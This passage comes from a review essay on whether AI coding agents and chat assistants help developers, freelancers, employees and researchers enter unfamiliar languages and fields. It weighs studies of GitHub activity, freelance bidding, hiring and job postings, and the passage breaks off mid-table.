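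The estimates also apply only to people who kept using Claude Code. Of the roughly 58,600 developers who adopted it between April and September 2025, 36,718 passed Quispe and Xu's filters, the main one being a minimum of five commits with Claude. The sample would mostly exclude people who tried Claude Code in an unfamiliar language, got poor results and gave up.

### Specialists and generalists

Quispe and Xu divided developers by how many commits they had made before adoption, then divided each half by how many languages they had used.

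| | Active languages per month before adoption | Change in active languages | Change in first uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy specialists | 0.75 | +2.2 | +0.98 |
| Busy generalists | 2.11 | +2.1 | +0.30 |
| Less busy specialists | 0.07 | +2.9 | +2.39 |
| Less busy generalists | 0.40 | +2.9 | +1.02 |

The changes cover the month of adoption. As the delegation model predicts, specialists started two to three times as many new languages as generalists who had been about as busy. This seems to count against Cohen and Levinthal's argument that people with broader knowledge learn new material more easily.

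The less active specialists provide little evidence, though. A developer who averages 0.07 languages a month for twenty months may have used one language once or twice, so almost anything she publishes next will count as a first use. She may have written Rust for years at work, or publicly before January 2024, but the data include neither.

The busy developers are a better test. Among them, specialists started more than three times as many new languages as generalists, a gap that is hard to explain by specialists having more languages left to try. Suppose a specialist knows two languages and a generalist knows eight. If only 12 languages are worth using, the specialist has ten left and the generalist has four, so the specialist should start 2.5 times as many. If 50 are worth using, they have 48 and 42 left and should start nearly the same number. Either very few languages are worth using,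 or the record misses many that the specialists already knew.

Quispe and Xu also expected developers with more general ability to start using more new languages, and used the number of commits as a proxy for ability. Developers with fewer commits started more. Quispe and Xu reasonably attribute this result to the proxy, since a sparse commit history makes more languages look new, so the study leaves their prediction about ability untested.

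### Whether chat assistants open new languages

Maintainers with free Copilot encountered more programming languages, and Italian developers started using fewer new ones when they lost access to ChatGPT. Both findings are evidence against the delegation model's assumption that a chat assistant is no help in an unfamiliar language.

The findings are partly compatible, because a language can be new to a developer's GitHub record without being very unfamiliar to the developer. In the earlier example, the chat assistant's net benefit was 5 times the developer's skill, minus 1 for using it, so it helped only if her skill exceeded 0.2. The Python developer's skill in Rust was 0.1, too low to benefit. A maintainer with years of C++ might start at 0.3 and gain 0.5, which would make slightly less valuable Rust projects worthwhile. Rust would be new to both developers' GitHub records. Many people who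 maintain popular projects probably have similar partial skill in several languages in which they have never published code.

Developers can also explore unfamiliar projects more easily than they can complete them. Copilot could save a maintainer enough time to explore one even if it couldn't help her finish it.

But the Italian study counts languages that developers used in their own projects, and it found falls in the use of systems and specialised languages, which few developers are likely to know already. This result and the BCG trial both suggest that the assumption is too strong. People may need general programming experience, rather than knowledge of the particular language, before a chat assistant can help. That would explain why Italy's newest users lost nothing on this measure and why early-career Python developers gained nothing in new libraries, though it doesn't fit the BCG consultants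 who had never coded.

The estimates for Claude Code don't depend on the assumption, because they measure only the agent's effect beyond that of chat assistants. But if chat assistants had already enabled people to work in some unfamiliar languages, agents account for less of the overall expansion than the model implies.

### Whether the new code was any good

None of these studies graded the code in the new languages, so they don't show that anyone's production frontier expanded to include a new language. A developer can publish almost anything in her own project, and a first use of Rust might be a program that people rely on or one that always crashes.

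According to Bonabi and colleagues, Kreitmeir and Raschky's four-day comparison found no overall change in the quality of Italian developers' output when Italy banned ChatGPT, but an improvement among the less experienced. ChatGPT may have been lowering the quality of less experienced developers' work, but the result doesn't separate familiar languages from unfamiliar ones.

The decline in active languages after adoption is no better a guide. Developers may have dropped a new language because the agent's code kept failing, or because the program was finished and worked. They may also have kept using it in private. Hoffmann and colleagues found that 45.5 percent of Copilot use occurred in weeks when the maintainer had no public activity.

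GitHub records whether a project's maintainers accept or reject the changes that outside developers propose. Researchers could compare how often maintainers accept the same developer's changes in familiar and new languages, before and after she starts using an AI agent. Suppose that maintainers accept 80 percent of a developer's changes in Python, which she knows well. If they also accepted 75 percent of the changes she made with the agent in Rust, which is new to her, that would be good evidence that she could produce usable Rust with its help. If they accepted 30 percent, most of her early Rust contributions would be unsuccessful attempts. Acceptance rates would not account for faults that maintainers overlooked, and maintainers overwhelmed by AI-written changes might reject good ones unread.

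## Freelancers who change fields, and what clients pay for expertise

A developer can publish code on GitHub even if nobody wants it, but on a freelance platform such as Upwork, a client has to choose and pay her. Clients post jobs, freelancers bid on them, and the platform records every bid and contract. Researchers can therefore see when a translator first tries to win programming work, and whether she gets it. According to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence*, these markets also cover many occupations and have high turnover and little regulation, so they should respond to new technology early.

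Bids are weaker evidence of ability than contracts. A bid on a Rust job shows only that a freelancer hopes to win it, and ChatGPT can write the bid for her.

### More bids for programming work

Liu and colleagues collected about 1.6 million jobs, and the bids on them, from a large unnamed platform between September 2021 and August 2023. They grouped the jobs into 1,082 submarkets by the skills clients asked for, then used a published index of AI exposure to identify the submarkets where the work is close to what language models do. Compared with the other submarkets, job postings in the exposed ones fell by about 20 percent after the release of ChatGPT and bids fell by about 15 percent, so the average number of bids per job rose. (The logarithmic changes in postings and bids are 22 and 17 percent.)

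The exposed submarkets included all the programming ones. The table shows approximate changes relative to unexposed submarkets.

| Exposed submarkets | Job postings | Bids | Bids per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | −20% | −9% | +20% |
| Other | −24% | −24% | +8% |

Clients cut back on programming about as much as on other exposed work, but freelancers kept bidding for it. The number of newly registered freelancers did not differ significantly between the two groups, so Liu and colleagues conclude that people already on the platform had shifted towards programming. The same pattern would appear if existing programmers each sent more bids, which ChatGPT could have made easier.

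To check, they followed 132,260 freelancers who had bid both before and after ChatGPT's release. For each job a freelancer bid on, they calculated the share of required skills that involved programming, then averaged these shares over the month. The average was 32 percent. After the release, it rose by 2.3 percentage points more among freelancers who had bid only in exposed submarkets than among those who had bid only in unexposed ones.

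The shift is small, and some of it may come from freelancers who aren't entering an unfamiliar field. The average rises when a translator starts bidding on Python jobs, but it also rises when a web developer stops bidding on design jobs. Freelancers who already programmed count as exposed, and the average doesn't separate them from newcomers.

Another result suggests that the difficulty of the new work mattered. Liu and colleagues found no significant decline in submarkets dominated by scripting languages, such as Python, relative to unexposed submarkets. Compiled languages, such as Rust, are usually harder for beginners, so if freelancers were entering programming with a chat assistant's help, one would expect them to start with scripting.

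### Who moved

Liu and colleagues then compared freelancers by their record on the platform. The programming share rose by 7.0 points among those with a perfect client rating and by 1.4 points among everyone else. The gap was wider when freelancers were grouped by past earnings. The share rose by 10.8 points among those who had earned anything before ChatGPT and fell by 0.7 points among those who had not.

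They interpret this as evidence that skilled people are better able to use AI to enter a new field, in line with Cohen and Levinthal's argument about absorptive capacity. But three-quarters of the freelancers had no rating, and those with one nearly always had the maximum. "Everyone else" is therefore mostly people without reviews, some of whom may be excellent, so the comparison separates established from unestablished freelancers more than good from bad ones.

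Past reviews give established freelancers an advantage over equally able newcomers. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) describes how Freelancer.com, another large platform, ranks bids for clients partly by the number and strength of a bidder's past reviews. The platform also limits how many bids a freelancer can submit each month. Someone without reviews may be able to deliver a Python script with ChatGPT's help but still have little reason to use her bids on such jobs, because clients will see her near the bottom of the list.

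Moving towards programming seems to have protected freelancers' income. Among exposed freelancers with earlier earnings, the monthly income of those who did not move fell by 20.8 percent relative to that of freelancers in unexposed fields. At the average income of $493 a month, this is about $1,230 a year, a serious loss in the developing countries where 92 percent of the platform's freelancers live. Those who moved earned 11.75 percent more per bid, and their total income did not change significantly.

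These figures probably exaggerate the benefit of moving into programming, since freelancers who expected to win programming jobs had more reason to try. They also cover income from all jobs, so they don't show how much came from programming or whether clients liked the code. Still, freelancers who failed completely at programming would have struggled to keep up their income while bidding for that work, so the figures are somewhat better evidence of acceptable work than a first use of a language on GitHub.

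### The opposite pattern on Upwork

Yiu, Seamans and colleagues, in *Worker Repositioning and Technological Change*, studied freelancers on Upwork over a similar period. They also found that exposed freelancers moved away from their previous fields. But in their data, highly skilled freelancers were less likely to change fields than others. They attribute this to adjustment costs, since a highly skilled person gives up more by leaving their field.

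A slide presentation of an earlier version, *Strategic Responses to Technological Change* (2024), describes three measures of these changes: whether the specialty in which a freelancer bid most often differed from that of the previous three months, how similar her current spread of bids was to her earlier one, and how concentrated her bids were. After ChatGPT's release, freelancers changed their main specialty more often and also concentrated on fewer specialties.

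A freelancer can leave a field in this sense without learning a new one. Suppose she sends 60 percent of her bids to translation jobs and 40 percent to editing jobs, then gives up on translation. Her main specialty has changed and her bids are more concentrated, but she was already bidding on editing jobs. The increase in concentration suggests that many of the moves may have been like this. If AI mainly helped people add unfamiliar fields, their bids should have become more spread out.

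The more skilled and experienced freelancers changed the spread of their bids less. They were more likely to mention AI in their profiles while staying in the same field, so they may have been using it to do their existing work better. This fits the German evidence, in which university graduates with long experience lost the most by moving to a very different occupation.

Yiu and colleagues' findings on the value of jobs are less settled. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reported from an earlier draft that freelancers facing more competition bid on proportionally fewer jobs worth over $1,000, especially if they were highly skilled. Manav Raj, one of the researchers, took this as a sign that AI was "leveling the skill deficit". The published article reports that freelancers more exposed to AI moved towards higher-value contracts, though the highly skilled were less likely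 to. Both results could be right, because the draft compared responses to growing competition, while the article compares levels of AI exposure. But it would be unwise to rely on either as evidence that AI has closed the gap between skilled and unskilled freelancers.

### How both studies could be right

The two studies define skill differently. In their strictest comparison, Liu and colleagues separate freelancers who had earned something from those who had earned nothing. Yiu and colleagues use the skill level that clients had specified for the jobs a freelancer completed, so their measure covers only people who had completed at least one job. Most of the freelancers they classify as low-skilled would therefore fall into Liu and colleagues' high-skilled group.

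Suppose that equal numbers of freelancers are beginners who have never won a job, ordinary freelancers with a steady record, and specialists. After ChatGPT, 1 percent of the beginners, 14 percent of the ordinary freelancers and 6 percent of the specialists change fields. Researchers who measured skill by earnings would compare the beginners with everyone else. They would find that 10 percent of people with a record moved and only 1 percent of those without one, so skill seems to help. If they instead used the level of completed jobs to compare ordinary freelancers with specialists, skill would seem to hold people back. In this example, the people who change fields most are competent enough to be hired but have not put so much into one field that they would lose a lot by leaving it.

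The studies also count different moves. A highly rated web developer who stops taking design jobs adds to the shift towards programming in Liu and colleagues' data, but keeps the same main specialty in Yiu and colleagues' data. Some of the disagreement may come from established programmers becoming more specialised, which Yiu and colleagues largely count as staying put.

Differences between the platforms may matter too. On the platform Liu and colleagues studied, demand for programming fell about as much as demand for other work exposed to AI. On Upwork, according to Knowledge at Wharton, demand for software development and data analysis held up better than demand for writing and translation, so a skilled programmer there would have had less reason to look for work in another field.

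### Push and pull

Freelancers may change fields because demand for their old work fell or because AI made a new field easier to enter. Only the second reason involves AI substituting for skill. Translators had a clear reason of the first kind, since *AI and jobs* cites a study by Qiao and colleagues that found freelance translators completed fewer tasks and earned less after ChatGPT's release. On Upwork, freelancers whose fields had shrunk were far more likely to move into entirely new categories of work than those whose fields had not.

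Liu and colleagues argue that AI also drew freelancers into programming, because they moved towards it even though demand was falling there too. If they had only wanted to escape falling demand, they would have done better to move to unexposed fields. But programming jobs paid about 44 percent more on average, and a freelancer who could already program a little might have turned to her best-paid skill when demand for her other work fell, without needing ChatGPT to do so.

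The 2.3-point figure also measures push better than pull. Freelancers in unexposed fields could use ChatGPT to write code too, so the difference-in-differences comparison removes any pull that affected everyone equally. It leaves mostly the extra effect of having worked in a field that AI threatened. Liu and colleagues also made a before-and-after comparison, in which the programming share rose by 5.0 points. That increase includes the pull, but also the effect of anything else that changed around December 2022.

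Upwork provides some evidence that AI may be drawing freelancers into new fields. Knowledge at Wharton reports a large increase in the number of freelancers bidding for software and data work, especially from outside the United States, and suggests that some were using AI to make up for a lack of formal training or weak English. Others may have been trained programmers who couldn't find a job, since technical hiring was already falling. Upwork's records could distinguish the two groups only if they showed what the newcomers had done before they joined.

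All of this evidence concerns chat assistants, and Liu and colleagues' data end nine months after ChatGPT appeared. An agent that could complete a small programming job from the client's description would help a translator much more than a chat assistant would, but the client could also use it and might not need to hire anyone.

### Whether clients still reward expertise

In *Who Benefits from Online Gig Economy Platforms*, Stanton and Thomas (2025) estimate that freelancers charge significantly more than their costs despite a large surplus of job seekers, because freelancers differ from one another and searching among them takes clients effort. Freelancers could lose some of that markup if AI makes them interchangeable, as the theory of commoditization would predict.

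Siddiq and Zhang tested the theory with data on 49,610 Upwork freelancers who won 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. They divided what a client can see about a freelancer into four parts:

- how she presents herself, such as her title, description and listed skills
- her credentials, including education, past jobs and portfolio
- her reputation from earlier contracts
- her hourly rate

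The first three are signals of human capital. Siddiq and Zhang used a language model to turn the text into numbers, then estimated for each quarter how well the four parts together predicted the number of contracts a freelancer won. The predictions explained about a third of the variation in that number.

They used Shapley values to divide a prediction among the parts. A part's Shapley value is the average of what it adds to the prediction over every order in which the parts could be added. Suppose the only parts are profile and price, and the model predicts 10 contracts for a freelancer when given neither. Her profile alone raises the prediction to 14, her price alone raises it to 11, and both together raise it to 16. The profile adds 4 if it comes first and 5 if it comes second, so its value is 4.5. The price adds 1 if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, so its value is 1.5. The two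 values add up to 6, the full difference between 10 and 16.

After ChatGPT, the combined value of the three human-capital signals fell by about 7.8 percent in the most exposed job categories relative to unexposed ones, and the value of price rose by about 1.1 percent. The changes were larger between April 2025 and March 2026, at −10.1 and +1.8 percent. Siddiq and Zhang conclude that hiring came to depend less on human capital and more on price.

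### What the 7.8 percent measures

The figure means that the signals contributed less to the predicted number of contracts, by an amount equal to about 7.8 percent of contracts. It does not mean that clients gave expertise 7.8 percent less weight than before. Part of the drop would happen even if clients valued expertise exactly as before. If they wanted fewer translations but still preferred well-qualified translators as strongly as ever, a profile listing "legal translator" would predict fewer contracts, so its measured value would fall.

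Contracts in the most exposed categories fell by about 7.0 percent relative to unexposed ones, and the changes in the four values have to add up to roughly that. Siddiq and Zhang acknowledge this and put more weight on how the fall is divided among the four values. But a profile shows which field a freelancer works in much more clearly than an hourly rate does, so one would expect the model to attribute most of the fall to the profile. The rise in the value of price is harder to explain this way, though it is much smaller.

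A second test addresses the question more directly. Siddiq and Zhang ranked freelancers by how much their human-capital signals had raised their predicted demand before ChatGPT, and compared the top half with the bottom half. In the most exposed categories, the top half's lead in contracts narrowed by 6.2 percent more than in unexposed ones, and by 10.3 percent more in the final year. Between expensive and cheap freelancers, demand shifted towards the cheap ones by 3.2 percent, which could be chance, and by 7.9 percent in the final year.

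This is what commoditization would look like, but the evidence is moderate at best. As a check, Siddiq and Zhang randomly shuffled the exposure scores among the 102 job categories 2,000 times. For the whole period, about 35 percent of the shuffles produced a change in the human-capital gap at least as large as the real one, and 41 percent did so for price. For the final year, 17 and 12 percent did. Only 4.4 percent of shuffles produced both changes together for the whole period, and 0.5 percent for the final year.

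The data have other gaps because Siddiq and Zhang saw each profile only once, in March 2026. If a copywriter rewrote her description in 2025, the analysis treats the new version as what clients saw in 2021. This problem doesn't affect past reviews, which the researchers could reconstruct from dated contracts, and it matters less for credentials, which don't change much. Freelancers who had closed their accounts by March 2026 are missing from the data, and they may have lost the most work.

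The hourly rates come from the same snapshot, so the study can show that clients shifted to cheaper freelancers, but not whether freelancers cut their rates. It also doesn't show that the cheaper freelancers were outsiders. They may have been less experienced translators whom AI had helped to catch up in their own field.

The study is also weak evidence about the Python developer. Translation scores 0.80 on its exposure index and back-end software development only 0.053, so many programmers are close to the unexposed comparison group. If agents had made programmers interchangeable by 2026, the study would largely have failed to detect it, and the change among programmers would have made the effect on translators look smaller.

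### Which expertise has lost value

Other studies suggest that the answer differs between fields. In Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer*, Hui and colleagues report that freelancers in occupations more exposed to AI lost 2 percent of their contracts and 5 percent of their earnings. Experienced freelancers who charged more for better work lost the most. This supports the idea that AI reduces the reward for expertise in work that AI does well.

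*Winners and losers of generative AI* (2025) found that demand for work complementary to AI became more specialised. Demand for machine learning programming grew by 24 percent, and demand for building AI chatbots nearly tripled, while demand for novices generally declined. Demand for writing, translation and other skills that AI could replace fell by 20 to 50 percent. A freelancer moving into the growing fields would have found clients asking for more expertise.

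Upwork's head of research gave a similar account to Axios in *AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study* (2025), saying that the higher earnings from AI work typically went to people already experienced in the field, such as machine learning experts who added generative AI. Upwork has an interest in presenting AI as good for its freelancers, but this claim gives little support to the idea that anyone can use AI to change fields.

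Clients may also pay less for expertise when they use it only to check AI's work. In interviews that Rajpal (2026) draws on in *From Producing to Validating*, freelancers described clients who produce routine work with AI and then hire someone to correct it for less than they used to pay for original work. Translators had already experienced this with machine translation. Repairing a fluent but inaccurate draft can take more care than translating from scratch, yet it pays less. The position paper gives no figures for how common the practice is. If it is common, the need for checking won't necessarily protect specialists' pay, because clients may not recognise how much knowledge good checking takes.

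### When clients stop believing the signals

Another possible explanation for the shift from profiles to price is that clients value expertise as much as ever but have more trouble recognising it, because anyone can now use AI to write a profile or proposal that reads like an expert's. Siddiq and Zhang cite two studies that found this with cover letters. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, an AI writing tool led freelancers to tailor their letters more closely to each job, but tailoring became a weaker predictor of whether clients responded. Galdin and Silbert (2025) found that tailored letters gave less of an advantage once AI made them easy to write.

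Clients may hire the cheapest freelancer either because they can't tell good freelancers from bad ones or because they think all are equally good. Signals that AI can't easily produce, such as past reviews, should help distinguish these explanations. If clients only distrusted profiles, they should rely more on reviews. But Siddiq and Zhang found that the value of reputation fell by about 2.9 percent, roughly as much as the value of self-presentation. They see this as a sign of something broader than distrust of freelancers' claims about themselves.

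All three values also fall when demand falls, which weakens the argument. Reviews themselves may also have become less informative. A writer's five-star reviews from 2021 show that she could write well then, but not whether she will now paste in a chatbot's draft. The credentials on a profile include job and portfolio descriptions that freelancers write themselves, which AI can improve as easily as any other text.

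The two explanations have opposite implications for an outsider. If clients think AI has made freelancers interchangeable, the Python developer can win a Rust job by charging less. But if clients think half the Rust experts on the platform are bluffing, they may insist on a record of completed Rust jobs, which she lacks.

### Skills that freelancers cannot prove

Freelancers who learn a new field with AI have difficulty proving their skills to clients. Imteyaz, Lopez and colleagues surveyed 71 freelancers recruited through Upwork and interviewed 20 of them for *Upskilling with Generative AI* (2026). They use the term "invisible competencies" for skills that people acquire with AI but cannot credibly show to clients. Weeks of asking a chatbot questions don't produce evidence that a client would recognise, such as a course certificate or a reference from a former colleague.

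Thirty-one percent of the freelancers surveyed said they used professional certifications to acquire skills. Imteyaz and colleagues think that freelancers often valued certificates more as proof of what they had already learned than for what the certificates taught. A bad review for early work in a new field can also hurt a freelancer's chances in her old one, so she may avoid the paid work that would both improve the new skill and prove it.

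The survey included only freelancers who had used AI to improve their skills, so it can't show how many freelancers do so. It also relies on self-reports of learning. Some of the invisible competencies may therefore not be real, and clients who doubt a freelancer's new skill may be right.

Sixteen respondents said AI had expanded their opportunities, for example by letting them offer new services, while 33 complained of more competition. "Beginners can now use AI to perform tasks that once required deep expertise," one wrote, adding that this sometimes lowered rates. The same freelancer may benefit from AI when entering a new field but face more competition from newcomers in their own.

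A test without AI would let the Python developer show that she had learned Rust. But a client who only wants a working program may not care whether she could have written it alone. She could instead offer a low price for a first small job, or let the client pay only after the program passes agreed tests. Either would give her a record of Rust work to show clients, even if she still relied on an agent.

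## Employees, occupations and sectors

Unlike freelancers, most knowledge workers have an employer who decides what they work on. A Python developer at a large firm may be able to write Rust with an AI agent but never get a Rust project, because the firm already has a Rust developer. Most of the evidence from ordinary employment comes from surveys, usage records and job advertisements. It suggests that many employees use AI for tasks outside their role, but shows little sign so far that they change occupation because of it.

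### Developers at Microsoft and Anthropic

In August 2026, Choudhuri and colleagues asked Microsoft developers whether AI let them do anything at work that they couldn't do before. Of the 331 answers analysed, 45 percent described familiar work done faster and 36.9 percent described work the developers previously couldn't do. Another 12.4 percent described work that exists because of AI, such as directing agents.

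One developer who had never had time to learn React, a tool for building web interfaces, had started doing front-end work. Another had relied on colleagues who knew SQL and data science for analysis and reports. A third, who had worked only on the back end, could now cover the whole system.

Skill substitution accounts for only part of the 36.9 percent. In about a third of these answers (12.7 percent of the total), developers described work they could have done but had put off. One, for example, used AI to write a script in an hour that would otherwise have taken about 30 hours. In the remaining 24.2 percent, developers lacked the skill, knowledge or capacity, and "capacity" includes people who only needed more people to do the work. Some of the answers about faster work, however, came from people who were learning unfamiliar subjects more quickly.

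Only 8.9 percent of the 4,000 developers invited responded, and those with a success to report may have been more likely to do so. The 36.9 percent comes to about 122 people, or 3 percent of everyone invited. The question also prompted respondents to think of an example, and nobody checked the quality of the new work.

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. On average, respondents estimated that they would not have done 27 percent of their AI-assisted work without Claude, the company's model. That share includes work they had the skills but not the time to do. A back-end engineer described building a complex user interface that surprised the company's designers.

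The engineers disagreed about whether to use Claude outside their expertise. Some used it to save time in peripheral fields, while others preferred to use it on familiar work because they could check the results. A security engineer described one of Claude's proposals as "really smart in the dangerous way", and thought it took experience to see the problem. Respondents were not anonymous and worked for the company that sells the tool, so they may have been too positive about it.

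### What employees ask AI to do

*Work at the Frontier* (Chin and Richmond, 2026) classified more than 800,000 work-related ChatGPT messages from American users in eight occupational groups. Most messages concerned generic tasks such as writing emails, while 21.8 percent concerned the user's own occupation and 16.8 percent concerned a different one. Of the non-generic messages, 43.5 percent concerned a different occupation, and this share reached 77 percent among customer-experience staff.

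Some of these tasks are more familiar to these workers than they sound. A salesperson who calculates financial data counts as doing finance work, although salespeople did such calculations long before ChatGPT. The study has no pre-AI figures for comparison.

People also have more reason to ask about what they don't know. Suppose a marketer spends 5 percent of her time on engineering tasks but sends four times as many messages per hour about them as about her other work. Engineering would then make up 17 percent of her messages. The share of messages about other occupations' tasks could therefore be high even if AI had not changed how she divides her time.

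AI agents may broaden employees' work further. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that over a quarter of the work that staff in the company's business functions did with its Codex agent was engineering and coding. But *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI is an unusually favourable setting, with no usage limits and plenty of training. Among ChatGPT and Codex users at other organisations, only 17.3 percent had used Codex in the previous 28 days.

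They also cite a field experiment by Dillon and colleagues (2025) in which workers got an AI tool for email, meetings and writing. The tool saved time, but there was limited evidence that it changed the mix of tasks people did. Such a tool is a poor test of whether AI can help a marketer program, but the result is a reason not to assume that workers spend the time they save on new fields.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) provides the most useful evidence on whether outsiders succeed. It covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code. For each session, Anthropic used a model to infer the user's occupation, their expertise in the task and whether they got what they wanted. "Verified success" also required firm evidence, such as passing tests or the user's confirmation.

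| Users | Sessions with verified success |
|---|---|
| Software occupations, sessions producing code | 34% |
| Other occupations, sessions producing code | 29% |
| Novices at the task, all sessions | 15% |
| Intermediate or better at the task, all sessions | 28–33% |

Expertise here means understanding the task, not necessarily coding. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if she knows exactly which rules a script for reconciling accounts must enforce. The agent seems to have replaced much of the knowledge of programming but much less of the knowledge of what the program is for. This supports the case for substitution, at least for people working on a problem from their own field, but is less encouraging for someone who understands neither the problem nor the code.

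The ratings of expertise and success come from the same transcripts, so a session that went badly could have made its user look like a novice. The records also don't show whether anyone later used the code.

### Broader job descriptions

If employers start expecting this kind of work from employees, their job advertisements should change. In *How Generative AI Adoption Alters the Demand for Cognitive and Social Skills*, Gulati, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) studied almost seven million postings from 595 American public companies. They compared roles that began to ask for generative AI skills with roles that did not, before and after ChatGPT's release.

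Employers added finance, human resources and legal skills to roles that called for AI, mainly non-managerial jobs outside those departments. The number of social skills they requested held steady, so the share of social skills among all skills fell by 3.4 percent. Gulati and colleagues think employees are handling administrative tasks themselves instead of going to a specialist. If employees were coordinating more with specialists, one would expect more of the change among managers.

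This is fairly good evidence that some jobs have become broader, but AI may not be the reason. A firm that merges two roles to save money might ask for AI skills in the same job advertisement. A marketing job that includes some budgeting is also still far from an accounting job.

*Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026) examines how far AI could do or speed up the tasks in 9.4 million American job postings. This exposure fell after the third quarter of 2023. Changes in the mix of jobs that firms advertised accounted for 52 percent of the fall, and changes in the tasks within similar jobs accounted for 39.5 percent. The rest came from the two changes happening together. The study compares periods and does not isolate AI's effect, but it shows that data on job titles can miss much of the change in what people do.

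### Hiring after Copilot

Raymond and Dillon provide better evidence of causation because they used contract reviews that firms had scheduled before GitHub Copilot went on sale to businesses. A year after its review, a firm's monthly technical hiring was 7.6 percent lower than at firms still waiting for theirs. Only some firms adopted Copilot because of the review, so the implied effect on those firms is larger, a 29 percent fall in quarterly hiring, or from 55 technical hires to about 39 at an average firm. This second estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent interval from a fall of 61 percent to a rise of 9 percent.

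Departures did not detectably increase. Firms mostly cut back on hiring juniors for roles that consist largely of coding. Among firms that adopted because of the review, junior software engineering hires fell by about 40 percent, while hires of experienced software engineers showed no clear decline. The share of junior technical hires who went into code-heavy roles fell from 72 to 52 percent. The rest went into roles that involve less coding, such as systems or design engineering.

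Firms also became more selective about experienced software engineers. After a review, new recruits were on average 1.3 years further past their first degree and 4.7 percentage points more likely to have a graduate degree. External hires into these positions fell by about 13 percent, while internal appointments did not change significantly.

Copilot could write some of the code that firms used to hire beginners to write, which gives some support to the view that AI can stand in for domain knowledge. But firms raised their requirements for senior roles. If Copilot had made programming knowledge easy to replace in those roles too, firms should have relaxed the requirements. This fits the view that AI is most useful to people who already know enough to design a system and check the code.

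The results don't rule out substitution between programming languages, though. Degrees and years of experience reflect general ability as well as domain knowledge, and Raymond and Dillon don't report which languages the recruits knew. A firm that hired a strong Python developer for a Rust job, expecting Copilot to help with the Rust, would also appear to have raised its standards. Existing staff may have broadened their work too, but the researchers could not observe how firms divided tasks. Their data end in June 2025 and so mostly cover the period before agents were widely used.

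Because junior hiring has fallen, a beginner who used Copilot to become productive in Rust within a month might still find fewer firms willing to hire her.

### Moves between occupations

*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses American survey records to compare job moves in two periods. Among people aged 22 to 25 in the most AI-exposed fifth of occupations, the monthly rate of moving to a less exposed occupation rose by 0.9 percentage points between the periods, relative to the rate for people aged 30 to 49. The 95 percent interval runs from a fall of 0.3 points to a rise of 2.1, so there may have been no relative change.

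Moves into exposed occupations are more relevant to skill substitution, because more people should have switched to work such as programming if AI made it easier to enter. The rate of these moves among young workers changed by −0.1 points relative to older workers, which is indistinguishable from zero. But this comparison would not detect an increase that was the same for both age groups.

*Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025), since updated with data to 2026, compares occupations whose exposure to AI increased by different amounts. For each standard deviation of extra exposure, the number of workers under 30 fell by about 8 percent between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2026. Unemployment among young workers in these occupations did not rise, which suggests that fewer people were entering them. This is evidence against a large influx of young outsiders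 into exposed work, though the work itself could have become easier even if jobs were harder to get.

None of these studies isolates AI's effect on moves between occupations or sectors. To do that, researchers would need to know which workers got AI and when, and follow their later jobs. They could use the distance measure from the German research on occupations to see whether workers with AI moved to more distant occupations and took smaller wage cuts when they did.

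A skill newly listed on a profile may not be newly learned. *Navigating the skill diversity frontier* (2026), which studies LinkedIn users, therefore adjusts for how often people had previously updated their profiles.

### Researchers who change fields

Academic researchers can choose what they work on more freely than most employees, and their publications show when they change topic. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026) tracks "pivot size", a measure of how far scientists move from their previous topics. Pivot size rose about 15 percent among advanced authors, from 0.223 in 2022 to 0.256 in 2025, but stayed roughly the same among junior authors.

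One would expect this if AI helped experienced people apply their general ability in new fields. The increase was larger, from 0.270 to 0.315, among authors in low- and middle-income countries where English is not the main language. AI may have helped them read and write in English as much as it helped with the science. But these are trends over time, and the rise was most pronounced among Chinese authors, so changes in Chinese research funding could also have contributed. Some scientists may have moved into AI research, which would increase their pivot size even if they never used AI in their work.

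Changing fields also has disadvantages that AI may not reduce. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) examined applications to PhD programmes at a large American university and found a penalty for applicants moving from another discipline. The penalty per unit of distance between disciplines was about three-quarters smaller for applicants with a recommender who had published in the new discipline (0.009, compared with 0.035). Admissions committees may have taken the recommendation as evidence of serious interest in the field, but these applicants may also have been better prepared.

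An applicant could use AI to learn the new field's methods and still have no one there to vouch for her. Established researchers who change fields face a different problem, as they tend to become less productive and get fewer citations. AI might make them more productive by speeding up their work, but it can't easily get researchers in the new field to read and cite that work.

### Barriers other than knowledge

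The law reserves some work for people with a licence. A salesperson can ask ChatGPT to explain a contract, but she can't represent her company in court. Nurse practitioners took over some work from physicians only after legislators changed the rules and the nurses completed further training. If AI makes more people capable of licensed work, licence holders may have more reason to defend the licensing rules.

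Employers also restrict who can do what. Raymond and Dillon describe how large firms control which employees can change live systems and require colleagues to review code before its release. Someone else would therefore have to approve the Python developer's Rust code. This requirement could make her move to Rust harder, but it could also make it easier, because a Rust specialist on the review team might catch errors she missed, although that specialist could probably have done the project instead.

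Someone also has to take responsibility when the work goes wrong. One developer in Choudhuri and colleagues' survey wrote, "I'm the gatekeeper of my development work", and took responsibility for any AI-generated part of it before it was merged. In earlier research, they found that developers were least willing to let AI act for them where they felt accountable for the outcome. An employee may reasonably turn down a task that AI could help her do if she would be blamed for a mistake she couldn't spot.

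A fixed cost of this kind can cancel most of AI's effect on entry. In the earlier example, where Rust projects were equally likely to have any value from 0 to 10, the agent lowered the developer's threshold from 9 to 5.9, so she accepted 41 percent of them instead of 10 percent. If getting approval and accepting liability raised both thresholds by 4, she would accept no projects without the agent and only 1 percent with it, although the agent would still save her just as much work.

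Clients and managers may also prefer a specialist even when an outsider's work is equally good, because they can't easily judge its quality. A freelancer with no record in a field can compensate by charging less for a project, but an employee usually can't, so she may need a manager who already trusts her.

Finally, people may stay in their field because they are still more productive there, even with AI. Suppose a Python developer and a Rust developer work on programs that need both languages. Without AI, each produces 10 units a day in their own language and 2 in the other. With AI, these figures rise to 15 and 9.

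| | Each works in their own language | Each divides the day between both |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 20 | 12 |
| With AI | 30 | 24 |

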